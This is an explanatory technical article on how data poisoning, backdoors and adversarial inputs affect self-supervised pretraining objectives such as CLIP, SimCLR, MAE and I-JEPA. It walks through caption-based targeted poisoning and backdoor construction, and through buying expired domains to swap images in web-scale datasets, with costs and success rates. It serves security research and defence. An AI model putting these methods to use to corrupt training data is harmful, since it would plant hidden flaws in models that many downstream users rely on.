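# Transfer of data poisoning and adversarial attacks across self-supervised pretraining objectives

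## Self-supervised objectives, the attacks on them, and what transfer means

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on unlabelled data, using parts of the data as the right answers. For example, the training program hides part of a photograph and the model fills the gap, or the program shows the opening words of a sentence and the model predicts the next one. In supervised learning, by contrast, a person labels every example with the right answer ("dog", "spam") and the model learns to reproduce those labels. Developers call the self-supervised phase pretraining because they usually then adapt the model to another task, such as sorting X-rays or answering customers' questions. Pretraining minimises a quantity called the pretraining objective, or loss.

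In image models, the encoder is mostly what is worth keeping after pretraining. It turns an input into a vector, called its representation. A good encoder gives similar vectors to pictures of similar things, so even a very simple classifier trained on those vectors can tell a heron from a stork after a few labelled examples.

Training without labels lets developers use far more data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million captioned images from the internet to train CLIP, OpenAI's image–text model. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained their image encoder MoCo on about 940 million public Instagram pictures. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that language models learn from trillions of tokens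 (words or pieces of words). No one reads through data of this size, so anyone who can put pictures or text where a web crawler will collect them can supply training data, and can do damage if they are hostile. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, made CLIP-style models misread a chosen photograph by adding a handful of false captions to a dataset of millions of image–caption pairs.

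That attack worked through captions, but many encoders are trained without them. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran et al., 2023) compares seven pretraining methods on ImageNet-1K, which holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the methods match cropped copies of a picture, some rebuild missing pixels, and some predict vectors. To work out whether one poisoned copy of ImageNet would harm all seven, we have to start with their losses, because a poison can only affect an encoder through what the loss makes it learn from the poisoned data.

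### What each loss draws from the data

Below, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=u^\top v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sharply a loss separates near matches from exact ones.

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. For a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs, with image vectors $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_i$, the loss is

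$$\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

so that each image has to pick out its own caption from all the captions in the batch, and each caption its own image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, found this slow, and settled for asking which text as a whole belongs with which picture. The training signal is therefore the pairing. A supplier chooses the picture, chooses the caption and, most usefully for an attacker, chooses to put the two together. A false caption does roughly the work of a false label.

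Image-only training has to find its pairs elsewhere. In a view-matching objective the training program makes two views of each image, that is, two copies with different random crops, colour changes and blurring, and pulls their vectors together. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, also pushes other images away. With $N$ images and hence $2N$ views in a batch, the loss for two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image is

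$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

which is small when view $i$ resembles its sibling $j$ more than it resembles any view of another image. Those other views are the negatives; a batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 of them for each matching pair. MoCo uses a loss of the same form but keeps its negatives in a queue of vectors from recent batches, so that their number no longer depends on the batch size.

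View-matching objectives train a model to recognise that two views came from the same image. The trainer creates these pairs, so a data supplier cannot choose the crops or declare that two different pictures belong together, but he can supply pixels that make the matching too easy. Chen and colleagues found that this can happen naturally when cropping is the only augmentation. Most crops of a photograph share a similar spread of colours, so a network can tell images apart by their colour histograms and reduce the loss while learning little about what the pictures show. Random colour distortion removes this shortcut, which is why the augmentations count as part of the objective and not as a detail of preprocessing. A poisoner's pattern has to survive these augmentations to affect a view-matching model.

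Other view-matching methods drop the negatives. BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, runs an online network on one view and a target network on the other, and minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BYOL}}=2-2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(q(z),z'\big)$$

where $z$ is the online network's vector, $q$ a small predictor on top of it and $z'$ the target network's vector: the online side has to predict what the target side makes of the other view. The target network's weights are a slow-moving average of the online network's. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, simplified this into SimSiam, which uses a single network for both views. Writing $p_1=q(z_1)$ and $p_2=q(z_2)$ for the two predictions, its loss is

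$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimSiam}}=-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}\big(p_1,\mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}\big(p_2,\mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big)$$

and each prediction has to match the other view's vector, with $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) marking a vector that training treats as a constant. The stop-gradient matters because these losses have a trivial solution, collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector. When Chen and He removed it, the loss went straight to its minimum of −1 and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the representations fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is guessing among 1,000 classes.

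DINO, by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, has a student network and a teacher network that each turn a view into a probability distribution over $K$ categories without names. The loss sums

$$H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_t^{(k)}(x)\,\log P_s^{(k)}(x')$$

over pairs of different views $x$ and $x'$, and it is small when the student's distribution for one crop agrees with the teacher's for another. The teacher sees only two large crops, the student also several small ones, so the student learns to infer the whole from a part.

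The supplier controls the pixels in BYOL, SimSiam and DINO, as in SimCLR, but these three objectives use no negatives. In SimCLR, a poisoned image also serves as a negative, and the loss pushes every other image in its batch away from it. In BYOL and SimSiam, the loss term for an image contains only that image's own views, so a poisoned image affects how the network treats other images only through the shared weights and statistics computed over the batch. This difference may affect the results. When Grill and colleagues trained BYOL and SimCLR with random crops as the only augmentation, which leaves the colour shortcut open, BYOL lost much less accuracy than SimCLR. The experiment involved no attacker, but it shows that the same shortcut in the same images can harm two objectives in one family unequally.

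Masked reconstruction works on a single copy of the image. The masked autoencoder (MAE) that He, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* cuts a picture into square patches, removes a random 75% of them, and has the network rebuild the missing pixels from the rest. With $M$ the set of removed patches, $x_p$ the true pixels of patch $p$ and $\hat x_p$ the network's guess,

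$$\mathcal L_{\text{MAE}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\|\hat x_p-x_p\|_2^2$$

which is the average squared error on the patches that the encoder did not see. The image's own pixels are the signal, and the supplier provides both the visible context and the right answer. MAE also lacks SimCLR's filter. It does well with cropping alone, and adding colour distortion lowers its accuracy slightly, so a colour pattern that SimCLR's augmentations would scramble can reach the MAE loss intact. On the other hand, a pattern small enough to fit into one patch is missing from the encoder's input in three passes out of four.

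A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also hides parts of the image but predicts their vectors. In the image version, I-JEPA, a context encoder looks at one large block of the picture with holes in it, and a predictor guesses the vectors $s_j$ that a second, slowly updated target encoder gives to the patches in $M$ other blocks $B_1,\dots,B_M$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{I-JEPA}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j\in B_i}\|\hat s_j-s_j\|_2^2$$

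The loss is small when the model can predict its own representation of the hidden part of the image from the visible part. Assran and colleagues chose such targets because they can leave out pixel detail that is irrelevant to content. A supplier still controls the pixels but has less control over the target than with MAE, because a faint texture becomes part of the target only if the target encoder preserves it. *From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) classifies image objectives by much the same distinctions, namely whether a method compares pixels or vectors and whether it aligns two views or predicts an unseen part from a seen one.

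Language models mostly train on next-token prediction. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and it falls as the model gives more probability to each token that actually came next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the order of the tokens as the supervisory signal and the whole objective as a chain of classification problems, each with the vocabulary as its set of classes. Whoever writes the text sets both the question and the answer in each of those problems. He also gets full weight for it. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* points out, the objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so within a document a planted falsehood counts for as much per token as the careful sentence beside it. Filters may remove the document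 before training starts, but the loss has no means of discounting it.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb E_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\Big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)\Big\|^2$$

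where $x_0$ is a training image, $\epsilon$ random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ a number that shrinks as the noise level $t$ rises: the network sees the mixture and estimates the noise in it. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likens the network to a "noise detective" and notes that predicting the clean image is an equivalent task. Indeed, anyone who knows the mixture and the noise can work out the image by subtraction. So although the trainer draws the noise, the supplier's image is still the hidden answer. The model of Ho and colleagues had no captions. Text-to-image models do, and for them the supplier regains the lever that he has with CLIP.

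These losses differ in who makes the association that the model learns. In image–text and next-token training, the data supplier makes it by writing a caption for an image or one phrase after another. In view matching, masked reconstruction, JEPA and caption-free diffusion, the trainer makes it from a single image. An attack that relies on false captions therefore has to change before it can work on an image-only objective. For example, Carlini and Terzis built their targeted poison from an unaltered photograph and a set of captions about something else. SimCLR or MAE training would discard the captions, leaving only repeated copies of an ordinary photograph, with no false association to learn.

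### Four attacks, and two places to mount them

In *targeted poisoning*, an attacker adds training examples to make the trained model misclassify one particular input. For example, the attacker might want a certain politician's portrait to be classified as "basketball", without needing any other portrait to be misclassified. The victim unknowingly trains on $\mathcal X\cup\mathcal P$, where $\mathcal X$ is the clean dataset and $\mathcal P$ is the set of poisoned examples.

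A *backdoor* is more general than targeted poisoning because it works on any input that carries a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small checkerboard patch, a slight change in an image's frequencies or an odd phrase. The attacker poisons the data so that the model treats these inputs as members of a target class. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so the flaw is hard to find by ordinary testing. For a backdoor to work, the model has to learn a rule about the trigger, whereas in targeted poisoning it only has to memorise one picture.

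In *availability poisoning*, the attacker alters the data so that any model trained on it learns poor representations overall. Such data are also called unlearnable examples. The motive can be defensive, for example when a photographer wants to publish her pictures but keep them useless for training. The colour histograms in SimCLR's crops show how this can work in principle. If the altered images contain a pattern that is enough on its own to achieve a low loss, the network can learn the pattern and neglect the content. It then does badly on clean images, which lack the pattern.

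An attacker uses *adversarial inputs* against an encoder that has already been trained, possibly on clean data. The attacker searches for a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that moves the input's representation far from where it should be or close to a target the attacker chooses.

The two poisoning attacks and the availability attack all assume an adversary who only supplies data. Carlini and Terzis's attacker injects a small number of examples and has no access to the data or algorithm that someone later uses to train a classifier on the poisoned encoder. A different adversary trains or alters an encoder himself and publishes it for others to download. He can choose the loss, use the gradients, and adjust the weights until the backdoor works. The literature often treats the two adversaries together. Kuniyilh and Machacy's (2026) review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal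 Contrastive Learning*, defines backdoor attacks as introducing "poisoned data or model updates" and covers both web-scraped datasets and federated learning, where several parties jointly train one model and a malicious party can send doctored updates.

The distinction between tampering with an encoder and poisoning its training data matters when comparing objectives, though it may not matter to a user who downloads a bad encoder. If an attacker plants a working backdoor by tampering with a BYOL encoder, this shows that the network's weights can hold a backdoor. It doesn't show whether BYOL training would learn one from poisoned images, because the attacker can minimise a different loss. Only experiments in which the attacker alters the data and the victim then trains normally can show what an objective learns from poison.

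### Three senses of transfer

"Transfer" already had a broad meaning in machine learning before security researchers adopted the word. It ordinarily means that a model trained for one thing is useful for another. For example, Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot transfer" to describe CLIP classifying images from a dataset it did not train on. Claims that an attack "transfers" are also somewhat loose, and can refer to at least three different findings.

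*Same-data transfer* means that one fixed poisoned dataset harms models trained on it with different objectives. For example, an experimenter poisons a dataset once, trains a SimCLR encoder and an MAE encoder on the same files, and finds that the attack works on both. This is the sense of transfer that matters when a poisoned dataset is already in circulation and people train many kinds of models on it.

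*Method transfer* means that an attack's idea works on a new objective after the attacker redesigns the poison for it. It is a claim about what a capable attacker could do if they know or guess how the victim will train.

*Input transfer* occurs when an adversarial image computed against one trained encoder also fools another, without any poisoning of the training data. It may occur because separately trained encoders can resemble each other. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JEPA encoders independently on different views of the same scenes and found that a single linear map often carries one encoder's vectors approximately onto the other's. On ImageNet, such maps fitted pairs of JEPA encoders better than pairs of reconstructive or contrastive ones. If such a map held for all images, a change that misleads one encoder would tend to mislead the other. But Zhang and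 colleagues fitted and tested their maps on ordinary images, so the maps may not hold for adversarial ones. A good fit between two JEPA encoders is also weak evidence that a map would fit well between a JEPA encoder and an MAE.

Some weak evidence also points in the other direction. Dutta and colleagues trained their own BYOL, MAE and I-JEPA models and scored how well each withstood having part of an image covered. BYOL scored 0.75, MAE 0.55 and I-JEPA 0.79, which suggests that the same alteration disturbs the three unequally. The evidence is weak because their MAE scored 1.000 with no spread on a second test, which measured similarity between augmented copies, and an encoder that gives almost the same vector to every image would also get that score.

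A clean test of same-data transfer would change only the loss, but in practice much else changes too. Assran and colleagues, for example, compare ImageNet results for models including a SimCLR convolutional network trained for 800 epochs, an MAE vision transformer trained for 1,600, and a DINO model trained for 300. If a poison worked on one of these models and not another, the difference could come from the objective, the architecture, the augmentations or the length of training.

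An attack's method can transfer even when its poisoned data does not. Suppose a poison made for CLIP has no effect on a SimCLR encoder, but a reworked version succeeds. The failure shows that this poison lacks same-data transfer from CLIP to SimCLR, while the later success shows method transfer. The failure offers some reassurance to someone worried about old CLIP poison in a downloaded image collection, but not to someone who expects an attacker to study their training method.

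Researchers can disagree about how much an attack can be reworked and still count as the same attack. If any poison that produces a backdoor qualifies, method transfer means only that each objective has some weakness, which is nearly impossible to refute. A stricter test is to identify the attack's mechanism and check whether the reworked version still uses it. The CLIP backdoor works by placing the trigger and the target class in a pair that the loss pulls together. CLIP pairs an image with its caption, whereas SimCLR pairs two views of one image, so the redesigned poison has to put the trigger and target in a single image. The mechanism is recognisably the same, so this can reasonably be called method transfer. An attack that instead exploited, say, the way a decoder fills in missing pixels would be a new attack, even if it kept the same name.

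In the second case, a company downloads a poisoned CLIP encoder and trains a traffic-sign classifier on top of it, and the trigger still works in the classifier. Kuniyilh and Machacy call this cross-task transfer. It is dangerous because one poisoned encoder can compromise many products. But "persistence" is a better word for it, since there was only one pretraining run, with one objective, and the classifier reused the encoder's weights. A flaw that persists through ten downstream tasks is not evidence that the same data would have harmed an MAE.

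The four cases can be told apart by counting what each one requires. Same-data transfer requires one poisoned dataset and at least two pretraining runs with different losses. Method transfer requires two pretraining runs with different losses and two versions of the poison. Input transfer requires two finished encoders and one altered input. Persistence requires one encoder and something built on it.

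### When an attack counts as a success

Whether a poison counts as working on an objective depends on how much effort the attacker made, how the experimenter evaluated the encoder, and what the result would have been without the poison.

The *poisoning budget* measures the attacker's effort, both as a number of examples and as a fraction of the dataset. Either figure alone is misleading. A budget of 0.01% is 300 images in the 3-million-image dataset that Carlini and Terzis used, which an attacker might upload in an afternoon, but 40,000 images in a dataset the size of CLIP's.

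The *readout* is the step from representation to prediction. In zero-shot text matching, CLIP compares an image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the nearest. A linear classifier is a single trained layer on top of a frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning also trains the encoder on labelled examples. Some researchers add a nearest-neighbour vote among stored representations, as Caron and colleagues did for DINO. A data poisoner controls only where the encoder puts an image, and the choice of readout can hide or reveal a change in that position. Readouts also differ in how much they reveal changes in ordinary accuracy. When He and colleagues deepened the MAE decoder from one block to eight, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5% with a linear classifier, but only from 84.8% to 84.9% after fine-tuning. With backdoors in CLIP-style models, Carlini and Terzis saw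 cases where zero-shot matching was vulnerable and a linear classifier was not. This makes it difficult to compare objectives, because an encoder trained on images alone has no text encoder to use for zero-shot matching. If CLIP fails under text matching and SimCLR holds up under a linear classifier, the readout may explain the whole difference.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target. For a backdoor, experimenters can measure it on a single model with many triggered images. A targeted poison is aimed at only one input, so they have to measure its success rate over repeated attempts. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and calculated the fraction that misclassified the chosen image as the attacker intended. For models that generate text or images, experimenters must also decide beforehand which outputs count as successes.

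The *baseline rate* is the same share measured on a model trained without poison. It is rarely zero, because a clean model misclassifies some images into the target class, and a conspicuous patch can confuse a model that was not trained on it. The clean model therefore has to be tested on the triggered images too, and the count should exclude images that truly belong to the target class.

A backdoor's success rate can mislead without a baseline from a clean model. Suppose a laboratory tests a backdoor on two image classifiers, each with 1,000 triggered pictures. One classifier sorts products into two classes, and the other distinguishes a hundred species of bird. After poisoning, the product classifier puts 53% of the triggered pictures into the target class, and the bird classifier puts 29% there. When the laboratory retrains both models on clean data and tests them on the same pictures,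 the rates are 50% for the product classifier and 1% for the bird classifier. Poisoning therefore raised the rate by 3 percentage points for the product classifier and 28 for the bird classifier.

So the poison moved about 30 product pictures and about 280 bird pictures. With two independent samples of 1,000 and rates near 50%, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from sampling alone. Training the same model twice adds more variation, so a gap of 3 points is hardly distinguishable from no effect. The rise from 1% to 29% is far too large to explain this way. A paper that reported only the rates after poisoning, 53% and 29%, would have led readers to worry about the product classifier instead of the bird classifier.

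## Poisoned captions in image–text training

The attack that Carlini and Terzis demonstrated in 2021 requires little more than the data supplier's freedom to pair any picture with any text.

### How the attack works

Suppose that the attacker wants CLIP to classify one particular photograph, $x'$, as "basketball". He begins with a caption set $C$, a list of texts about basketball. Carlini and Terzis tried two sources for it. One was the training data itself, where they searched for captions containing the word. The other was the set of 80 phrases, such as "a photo of a basketball", that CLIP's developers use for zero-shot classification. The searched captions are a little noisy (one describes a hoop with no net on the side of a house), but most of them fit and the attack tolerates the rest. The attacker then pairs the same photograph with every caption,

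$$\mathcal P=\{(x',c): c\in C\}$$

and gets these pairs into the dataset.

A backdoor needs one change. The attacker now takes many unrelated pictures $x_i$, overlays the trigger $b$ on each, and gives them the basketball captions:

$$\mathcal P=\{(x_i\oplus b,\,c): c\in C\}$$

The pictures might show a kitchen, a horse and a street at night. The trigger is the only visible thing they share, so a model can use it to predict the captions.

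Carlini and Terzis tested the targeted attack on Conceptual Captions, which holds 3 million captioned web images, and on a 15-million-image subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures. They chose each target photograph at random from images held out of training and each target class at random from ImageNet's 1,000, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs to the training data. Across 32 trained models, with three poisoned pairs in 3 million, zero-shot matching assigned the target photograph to the attacker's chosen class about 40% of the time, compared with about 0.1% expected from a clean model.

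On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million succeeded about 20% of the time, half the rate on the smaller dataset with the same fraction of poison. This may be only weak evidence that larger datasets offer some protection. If each rate is based on 32 outcomes, the standard errors are roughly 9 and 7 percentage points, and the gap is less than twice its own standard error.

Backdoors took more compute to study because each model can hold only one, so each setting needed its own 32 models. With 300 triggered pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about half the time. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images.

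For further experiments, Carlini and Terzis used a measure that takes less computation: the similarity between the vectors of two different pictures that both carry the trigger patch. In a backdoored model it averaged 0.78, against about 0.1 for two natural pictures. This comparison doesn't isolate the backdoor's effect, since the patch might make pictures look alike to a clean encoder too. But the patch covered less than 1% of the image, and in some models where poisoning failed to create a backdoor, triggered pictures were hardly more alike than natural ones, so the patch by itself seems to contribute little.

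By this measure, the number of poisoned examples predicts the backdoor's strength better than their share of the data over the range tested, at least until that share becomes very small. When Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned pairs and increased the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the backdoor stayed about as strong. With 75 poisoned pairs, it kept its strength up to a dataset of about a million pairs and then weakened. Larger models were more vulnerable. Networks with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did.

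### Which encoder moves

Someone who mislabels an image in supervised training leaves the model only one way to fit the label, which is to change how it treats the image. CLIP has two encoders, and it can fit a false pair by moving the picture's vector towards the caption's, the caption's towards the picture's, or both. The gradient shows this directly. Take the half of CLIP's loss in which image $i$ has to pick out its caption, write $p_{ij}$ for the probability it gives to caption $j$, and let $\ell_i=-\log p_{ii}$. For vectors of length 1, and ignoring the step that rescales them, training pushes the two vectors in the directions

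$$-\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_i}=\frac1\tau\Big(v_i-\sum_j p_{ij}v_j\Big),\qquad -\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial v_i}=\frac1\tau\,(1-p_{ii})\,u_i$$

Training moves the embeddings of the image and its caption towards each other, and moves the image's embedding away from those of captions the model currently confuses with its own. No term in the loss favors moving the image over moving the caption.

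To get a photograph of a dog misclassified as a basketball, an attacker needs the image encoder to move the photograph's embedding towards text about basketball. If the model instead learned to match one odd sentence about basketball with the photograph, the embedding of "a photo of a basketball" would stay where it was and the photograph would still be classified as a dog. Carlini and Terzis address this by varying the captions. With fifty different captions attached to one photograph, the model can shift either fifty text embeddings or one image embedding. The fifty captions also resemble thousands of accurate captions for real pictures of basketball, so shifting them towards the dog would raise the loss on all those pairs. The photograph's embedding is much less constrained. In these experiments the photograph came from held-out data, so the training set did not contain it with an accurate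 caption.

This is an argument about which solution is easier to learn, and Carlini and Terzis did not test it by comparing varied captions with a single repeated one. The similarity of 0.78 supports it for backdoors, because it involves no text, so the image encoder must have changed. Yang, He and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on data that paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, then searched for images using new sentences about sheep. They also repeated the training with one or both encoders frozen. The table gives the share of searches that returned an aeroplane among the first ten results.

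| Encoders free to change | Captioned Flickr and PASCAL photographs |
|---|---|
| Both | 93.6% |
| Image encoder only | 92.0% |
| Text encoder only | 91.2% |
| Neither | 3.2% |

The attack can work almost entirely through either encoder. When both encoders were trained, the image vectors changed more than the text vectors, as Carlini and Terzis's reasoning suggests, although the poison in this experiment varied both the pictures and the captions. An attacker may also prefer to target the text side. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that they could attack the text encoder, and *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) develops text-based attacks on CLIP pretraining.

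### The caption as a label

The likeness between a caption and a label can be made exact. A supervised classifier stores a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and its loss for an image with vector $u$ and label $y$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{w_y^\top u}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top u}}$$

If CLIP's text encoder is frozen, the image half of its loss has the same form, with $v_j/\tau$ in place of $w_k$. The captions in the batch are the classes, and each image's own caption is its label. The argument that a false caption works like a false label starts from this correspondence.

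1. Training moves an image's vector towards the vector of whatever caption came with it, true or false.
2. Captions about the target class lie close to the phrase that stands for that class at test time.
3. The image encoder does enough of the moving.
4. The attacked input resembles the poisoned examples in the respect that the encoder learned.
5. The classifier picks the class whose phrase lies nearest to the image.
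6. Therefore the classifier assigns the attacked input to the target class.

The loss trains the model to match each image to its caption whether or not the caption is true, though false captions take longer to learn. Honest pairs from one category push the model in similar directions and reinforce one another, while a false pair gets little reinforcement and needs repeated exposure before the model learns it. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) observed that early in training, the image and caption in a poisoned pair come together more slowly than those in an honest pair, and they built a defence on this difference.

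CLIP's list of classes also changes with every batch, and two captions about basketball in the same batch count as wrong answers for each other's images. In principle, a large number of poisoned pairs could therefore weaken each other's effect, but this rarely happens at realistic budgets. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million and batches of 1,024, a batch contains on average 0.1 poisoned pairs.

The attacker doesn't have to bring the captions close to the class phrase, because honest data has already taught the text encoder what "basketball" means. He only has to attach his picture to that existing concept. An experiment by Yang, He and colleagues suggests that the picture does become attached to the concept. They implanted the sheep-to-aeroplane association with pairs from one dataset, Visual Genome, and tested it on sentences and pictures from another. Aeroplanes appeared among the first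 five results in 88.0% of searches, against 17.6% for a baseline of randomly chosen texts. The attack worked less well when the target was "person". Yang and colleagues attribute this to the many ordinary pictures that already contain people, which mean that a fixed share of poison has more honest pairs counteracting it.

The attacked input resembles the poison trivially in targeted poisoning, where it is the same photograph. In a backdoor it is a new picture, and the trigger has to outweigh everything else in it. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, report a result that bears on this. They trained CLIP on 50,000 pairs, of which 250 were poisoned. Pictures that really showed the target class, with captions to match, gave a success rate of 87.1%. Pictures of other things, with the same kind of captions, gave 100%. A plausible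 reason is that a dog in the picture already accounts for the word "dog" and leaves the trigger with less to explain. The false caption is then an advantage for the attacker, and not just a cheap substitute for a picture of a dog. (The poison made up 0.5% of the data, fifty times the share in Carlini and Terzis's main backdoor result; the 0.05% printed in the paper does not fit its own counts.)

The argument's nearest-phrase step holds only for zero-shot matching, since a linear classifier on the same encoder can give a different answer. The argument therefore supports a fairly strong conclusion about zero-shot use of CLIP and a weaker one about the encoder in general.

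### What is left without the text

Image-only training discards the captions, so an attacker can't use them to assign a picture to a class. It also has no text encoder that has learned from clean data how to embed "basketball". The backdoor's poisoned data becomes a set of unrelated pictures with the same patch. An image-only model may well learn to detect the patch, and perhaps to give patched pictures similar vectors, but nothing in the data connects the patch to basketball.

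The attack should transfer wherever the data supplier chooses which two items are paired and one of them belongs to a modality in which clean data has given the target class a stable representation. Sound recordings with written descriptions, videos with subtitles, and the captioned images used to train text-to-image models meet both conditions. Using a contrastive loss does not by itself meet either condition. SimCLR's loss is almost the same as CLIP's, but the trainer creates its pairs by cropping images. Captioning models use a quite different loss but are more like CLIP in this respect, because the supplier chooses their image–caption pairs.

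Chen, Gui and colleagues also tested the reverse by putting poisons designed for image-only training into CLIP's data. Success ranged from 59.3% to 99.9%, depending on the poison. CLIP cannot train on images without text, so each poisoned image had a caption, and the rates do not show how well the images would have worked alone.

### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

These attacks work only if the attacker can get his pairs into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this. Large image–text datasets are generally lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire after the maintainer compiles the list but before a user downloads the images, and anyone can buy an expired domain and serve different images from it. Carlini and colleagues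 call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data at the same address.

Carlini et al. (2023) estimated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million pairs of image links and captions. To find out whether people still downloaded the images in such datasets, they bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

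The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. The attacker therefore looks for captions that already mention the target class, buys the domains that host their images, and serves his chosen photograph at those addresses. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only domains that together cost $1,000. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained a CLIP model. In zero-shot classification, the model assigned the targeted image to the attacker's chosen class in 60% of cases. A variant meant to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. These rates are rough because they come from a single trained model and, for the first attack, ten target classes, but the dataset was over a hundred times larger than Conceptual Captions.

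Swapping the picture after the list is built also lets the attacker avoid checks on whether images match their captions. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), the maintainers of LAION-5B, a later list of more than 5 billion pairs, took captions from the descriptions that page authors write for their images and used CLIP to score how well each picture fitted its text. A crude mismatch would score badly, but the maintainers scored only the pictures that were there when they built the list.

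Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for signs that anyone had already done this and found none. The one domain that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. People have tried to taint training data openly, though. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on the art site ArtStation after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Users uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" for future models to learn from.

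After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, published cryptographic hashes of the images. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file does, so users who check it will reject swapped images, but also many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Most of the others failed to match because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A strict check therefore discards over 60% of the images still online. Hashes also don't help against someone who posted a false image–caption pair before the maintainers built the list, because the poisoned image matches its published hash.

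The original LAION-5B is no longer available, as *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, and many of its image links have died. LAION has replaced it with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned list of about 5.5 billion pairs. The $60 price therefore applies to the dataset as it was then, and the cost of attacking a current model is harder to estimate. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that developers of image generators have become wary of disclosing their training data, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much these models still depend on LAION. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to pick the right domains, but it doesn't stop a crawler from collecting false pairs on ordinary web pages.

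### Sigmoid losses and caption generation

CLIP's loss is no longer the only common choice. SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), replaces the competition among captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of image and caption in the batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SigLIP}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(y_{ij}\,(a\,\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_j)+b)\big)$$

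Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $y_{ij}$ is $+1$ if image $i$ and caption $j$ were supplied as a pair and $-1$ if they were not. The supplier still decides which combinations get the $+1$, so SigLIP should be open to the same attack under the caption-as-label argument.

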